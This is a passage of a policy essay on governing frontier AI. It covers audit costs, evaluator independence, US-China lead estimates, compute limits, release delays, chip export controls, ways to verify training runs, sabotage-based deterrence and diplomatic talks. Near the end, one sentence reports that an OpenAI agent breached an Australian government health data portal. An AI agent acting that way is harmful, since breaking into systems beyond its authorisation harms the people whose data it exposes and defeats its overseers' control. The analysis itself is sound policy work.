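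A $5 million annual audit would cost Anthropic 0.007% of its revenue and a start-up with $50 million in revenue 10%. But the start-up would be exempt from the federal audits that Obernolte and Trahan proposed, which apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. At that threshold, the same audit would cost 1% of revenue. According to the column, Meta has the most to lose, but its annual profit is more than $60 billion, so audit fees can hardly be the reason. An approval process that made it harder to publish open weights would hurt Meta much more.

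Critics also question whether evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says it is partly funded by the philanthropic group Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is a good reason not to make METR the industry's only auditor. But METR has also published findings about Anthropic's accelerating research that were awkward for the company, which counts against the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic.

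Anthropic argues that voluntary restraint leaves out companies that refuse to take part. Amodei wrote that regulating all American frontier developers was the most effective way to slow the pace, because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI development wouldn't stop while Washington worked toward a consensus, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

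That reply fits the race models, in which one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Antitrust law may also forbid Sacks's alternative, which was for the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, yet he told them to stop pretending that the law had to be suspended.

Opposition to an antitrust exemption extends beyond Sacks and conservative outlets. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. An exemption would be easier to abuse than an audit, because rivals allowed to coordinate release dates could also use their meetings to limit price competition.

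Sacks would rely more on product liability. The EU's strict liability rules for products, including software, start on December 9 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). They will give victims of ordinary defects a better chance of compensation, but will help little after a disaster that bankrupts the company.

In California and New York, disclosure requirements survived while mandatory audits disappeared. If large developers had captured the process in the way Sacks describes, one would expect expensive audits and licences to survive and lighter duties to disappear. Illinois's law fits his account better, but the new costs it imposes on large developers aren't necessarily evidence of capture. So far the companies have been more successful at weakening rules than at using strong rules to keep rivals out. That could change if Congress adopts a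 federal approval process, especially one that depends on evaluators the companies choose.

Under the June draft in Congress, a federal office would license the auditors, but each developer would hire its own, so an auditor known for being strict could lose business. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient auditor.

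## Whether rivalry between the United States and China rules out regulation

Congress could set the same rules for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it can't control how fast DeepSeek or Alibaba develop AI. Trump and Sacks both object to regulation on this ground. The strongest form of this objection should trouble even people who care only about safety. Suppose a law slows every American developer by a year, and Chinese developers reach the most dangerous capabilities first, perhaps with fewer precautions. The danger still arrives, and the United States has less influence over the response.

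This argument makes three assumptions:

- China is racing for the same prize as the United States.
- Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down.
- Neither government could check whether the other was keeping an agreement, so they can't slow down together.

The objection also applies only to rules that slow developers down. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act can't delay a release, so they reduce the United States' lead very little, if at all. The objection is much more serious for limits on research compute or required long waits before developers use new models internally.

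### How fast China would go on its own

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already proved, and benefit from espionage and gossip. They can also wait a few months and buy training data and practice environments for far less than American labs paid.

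Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average. (The four-month lag mentioned earlier is for open-weight models from any country, under a looser test of what counts as catching up.) Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk guesses that counting the models American companies have held back would add another two months to the American lead.

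ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, to estimate how much of China's progress comes from following American work. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation makes up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch observes, which gives the estimate some support, though the evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

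These estimates suggest that if American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers might catch up in six or seven months by copying existing models. They would then have to advance on their own, which is slower: without models to copy, they would have needed 13 or 14 months to get that far. People who raise this objection are therefore right that China would eventually take the lead, but wrong to assume that it would keep its present pace throughout.

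### Limits on compute and delays of release

ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. One limits what developers put into their research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before, so giving up a large share costs less ground than one might expect. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25:

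| Compute American labs give up | Remaining advantage in compute | Lead if China can't draft | Lead if drafting wins back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

If drafting is worth a fixed 6.5 months instead of half the lead, Chinese developers catch up once the Americans give up 75%. Drafting alone can't put them ahead, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

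ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a sizable part of its lead under limits of this kind, but probably not all of it. That is plausible for a cut of half, but less plausible for AI Futures Project's proposal, which in Gan's model would cut the share of compute used for capability research from 50% to 5%, as in the bottom row.

The other policy lets labs keep building but makes them hold each new model longer for safety tests. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and Chinese developers match it in October. Now suppose a law delays the release until September. If Chinese developers still needed seven months to copy the model, they would match it the following April. But if they could build an equal model on their own 13 months after the American lab finished, they would match it in February. The gap measured from when the lab finished the model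 would then grow from nine months to 13, while the gap customers see, measured from its release, would shrink from seven months to five.

According to ChinaTalk, too, release delays would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese labs and might widen it. American labs would lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. But delaying a release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities.

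### What could upset these estimates

One counterargument is that Chinese developers make up for their lack of chips with better algorithms. ChinaTalk doubts this, because labs with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries spread to American labs too.

American labs are also trying to stop distillation. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow toward 13 months, which would leave more room for limits on compute. Release delays would then do less to hold China back, because its labs would be gaining less from distilling American models.

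The defences may not last, however. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A coding agent's actions also remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, so Chinese developers can train on the code it writes, test whether it works and improve their own models from there. They appear to have copied most in coding, according to ChinaTalk, which cites an Alibaba campaign that collected 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Copying in this area matters because coding agents do much of the work in automated AI research.

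The relation between compute and months of lead is based on past progress. If AI research began to speed itself up, each month of lead would matter more, and a government might be less willing to give any up. Chinese developers could also get more chips.

ChinaTalk argues that its findings strengthen the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for China. They do for a rule that delays American developers by a few months, but not for Amodei's extra year or two. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would catch up within about 14 months, even if they couldn't benefit from following American ones. Slowing down for a year or two would therefore require Chinese developers to slow down too, or American ones to keep making progress in the meantime.

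### What chip export controls add

In ChinaTalk's framework, doubling China's computing power would shrink America's lead as much as halving America's own computing power. By limiting China's computing power, export controls can therefore give the United States room to adopt safety rules at home.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. IFP's estimate of a 16-fold American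 advantage already counts the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, so the advantage should grow if the rule works.

Critics say the controls backfire. Meicen Sun, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, argues in USCNPM's *Winners Can't Take All in AI* that the shortage of chips reportedly pushed Chinese developers toward more efficient methods and led to DeepSeek. She quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who called the controls a "failure" but had a commercial interest in selling more chips. DeepSeek shows that the controls didn't stop Chinese progress, but it doesn't show that China would have made less progress with more chips.

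Sun also argues that the two countries do better research together. She cites a study of 350,000 scientists and five million papers, which found that work by American and Chinese co-authors had more impact. Strong researchers may be more likely to find partners abroad, so the study doesn't prove that cooperation caused the greater impact, but it does suggest that cutting ties would harm research.

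Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to make its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will give the United States an advantage for some time. But American officials can't license the chips China makes itself, and foreign inspectors would find them harder to count.

### Whether China is in the same race

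China's government has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, when it set 2030 as the target date. But a country could lead in AI without building superintelligence first. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China also makes companies register chatbots and undergo a security assessment before offering them to the public. Much of that review concerns political content, but it shows that Beijing is willing to impose rules that hinder its own developers.

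Xi Jinping's public statements fit a strategy of spreading AI widely. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he promoted open-source AI in July and offered to help developing countries use it. He has also proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries. These plans would win China customers and influence whether or not it built the most capable model. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

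Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek says its aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. American executives talk similarly, so these statements are better evidence of what the companies want than of what Beijing will pay for.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk makes cooperation look like a concession, leaves less time for careful agreement on rules, and can persuade the other side to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing for superintelligence, warned in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the United States could cause such a race by basing its policy on the belief that China is already in one.

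The missile gap described earlier is a good precedent for one part of this argument, that one side's precautions can change the other's plans. China's push for its own chips is a more recent example. But a government that only wanted better factories would also want a secure supply of chips, so the push doesn't show a race for superintelligence.

People can argue that the contest is real without proving that Beijing is aiming for superintelligence. Bessent said American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Even a country that wants AI mainly for its industries will want better coding agents, which can also help write cyberweapons and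 build stronger models.

That reply supports part of the objection, because Chinese developers would probably keep going whatever Beijing thinks of superintelligence. But China's aims affect how hard it would push once it had caught up. A government that expects the winner to rule the world might accept great danger to win, while one that wants productive factories has less reason to. The second government's situation is closer to the 60/40 split in the first section, which makes cooperation easier.

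### What an inspector would have to find

Even if both governments wanted to slow down, they would need a way to check on each other. What they would have to detect depends on the agreement. To verify a ban on training runs above a certain size, they would need to find large groups of chips working together. A limit on AI research would also require them to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next.

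GPT-5, with its estimated 66 trillion trillion operations, gives a sense of the scale. Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling:

| Chips in a secret project | Time to train a model like GPT-5 | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 191 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 19 days | 140 megawatts |

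A project that draws 140 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records, but inspectors would have less than three weeks to stop it before training finished. Inspectors would have about six months to find a smaller project, which could pass for an ordinary data centre. Better training methods would shorten both times. If training needed only a third as many operations, the smaller project would finish in about two months.

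The United States' lead over China sets a rough deadline for detecting a violation. If China is six or seven months behind, the United States would lose little by discovering a Chinese violation after one month, but could already be behind if discovery took a year. China would want to detect an American violation sooner, since it starts from behind.

Inspectors could use several methods:

- Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres.
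- Customs and sales records can show who bought chips, and inspectors at chip factories can count how many were made.
- Visits to data centres can confirm that the registered chips are there.
- Spies and whistleblowers can report projects that the other methods miss.
- Records kept on the chips themselves can show what they were used for.

Yonadav Shavit described that last method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would also keep enough information about every training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a secret run uses 1% of the registered chips, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling can't detect unregistered chips, so Shavit's scheme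 also depends on tracking the chip supply.

The world's dependence on TSMC and ASML makes new advanced chips easier to count, but smuggled chips and those China makes itself are harder to count. No agreement between states yet relies on records stored on AI chips, and a government with physical control of a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it. Inspectors might also steal trade secrets. Anthropic insisted on redactions even with evaluators it had chosen, and Google would be very unlikely to give Chinese officials better access.

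Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise, but they also note that more advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. For now, the two governments could probably check a limit on very large training runs with some confidence. They would find it much harder to check a limit on the speed of research in each country's labs, and a country worried about recursive self-improvement would most want to know that speed.

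### Sabotage instead of inspection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that doesn't require a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. Each state would know this and so wouldn't try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already more or less in this position, because data centres are large, fixed and vulnerable.

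The main weakness of this plan is that a state has to know when to act. A missile launch is visible, but a discovery that speeds up AI research might leave no sign outside the lab. If a state has a 50% chance of noticing a bid in time and its sabotage then works half the time, the bid still succeeds 75% of the time. A state might also attack a project that was no threat. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so the other side may doubt that the state would do it. Sabotage may not have a lasting effect, because a developer can keep copies of its model in several places.

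Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since expressed doubt that people could control a superintelligence at all. In November 2026 he called for AI researchers to depart from the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence".) Threats of sabotage can delay a rival's project but don't make anyone's AI easier to control.

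Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is self-defeating because it makes war and losing control of AI more likely. They add that the winning government could gain enough power over its own citizens to destroy the democracy it set out to defend. In their view, the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, much like the assurance game, so better verification could be enough to end the race.

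Their argument works only if leaders take those dangers seriously. Trump told fellow leaders in Shenzhen in November that superintelligence was "almost completely good". A president who believes that and expects to win may see the race as a prisoner's dilemma or as no dilemma at all, and better inspections wouldn't change his mind.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"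 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

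Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. This partly reverses the objection that rivalry with China rules out regulation, because the United States can't warn China about an accident that American developers have kept secret. California requires some of this reporting, but no federal law does.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. In 2024, Xi had agreed with President Biden on a narrower principle, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA notes that the new understanding wasn't in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An outsider can't easily tell whether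 an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it automatically. The understanding may still be useful as a rule for each country's own officers.

Bessent had said before the trip that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri similarly suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared testing standards wouldn't limit either country's speed, but they would weaken the complaint that only one side bears the burden of testing.

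The next exchange was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it took place. The meeting may have happened quietly or been postponed, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of failure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Nothing agreed since then slows development in either country, and the new chip controls came three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

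### The British proposal

Britain, which leads the G20 in 2027, wants a wider agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he hoped the group would sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit the following November, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He based his warning about AI on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It was also highly uncertain about how quickly AI would outgrow human control.

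IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that Burnham proposed:

1. People stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
2. Developers disclose risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks.
4. The public benefits from AI, for example through science and medicine.

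None of these limits how fast AI is developed, though the first could justify a limit if it became clear that people were losing control. Incident reports and independent assessment would also help governments check compliance with a stricter agreement later. The institute was expected to publish draft technical standards before the Miami summit.

Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until November 2027. A year's wait would be longer than the American lead over China, by ChinaTalk's estimate. G20 declarations also aren't legally binding, so each country would still have to pass its own laws.

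Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the United States and China on board. Xi has called for international cooperation on AI but hasn't publicly committed China to Burnham's four safeguards. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His government spends only about $10 million a year on its counterpart to Britain's institute, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Incident reporting may be Burnham's best place to start, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed to it in principle and it would not slow either of them in the race.
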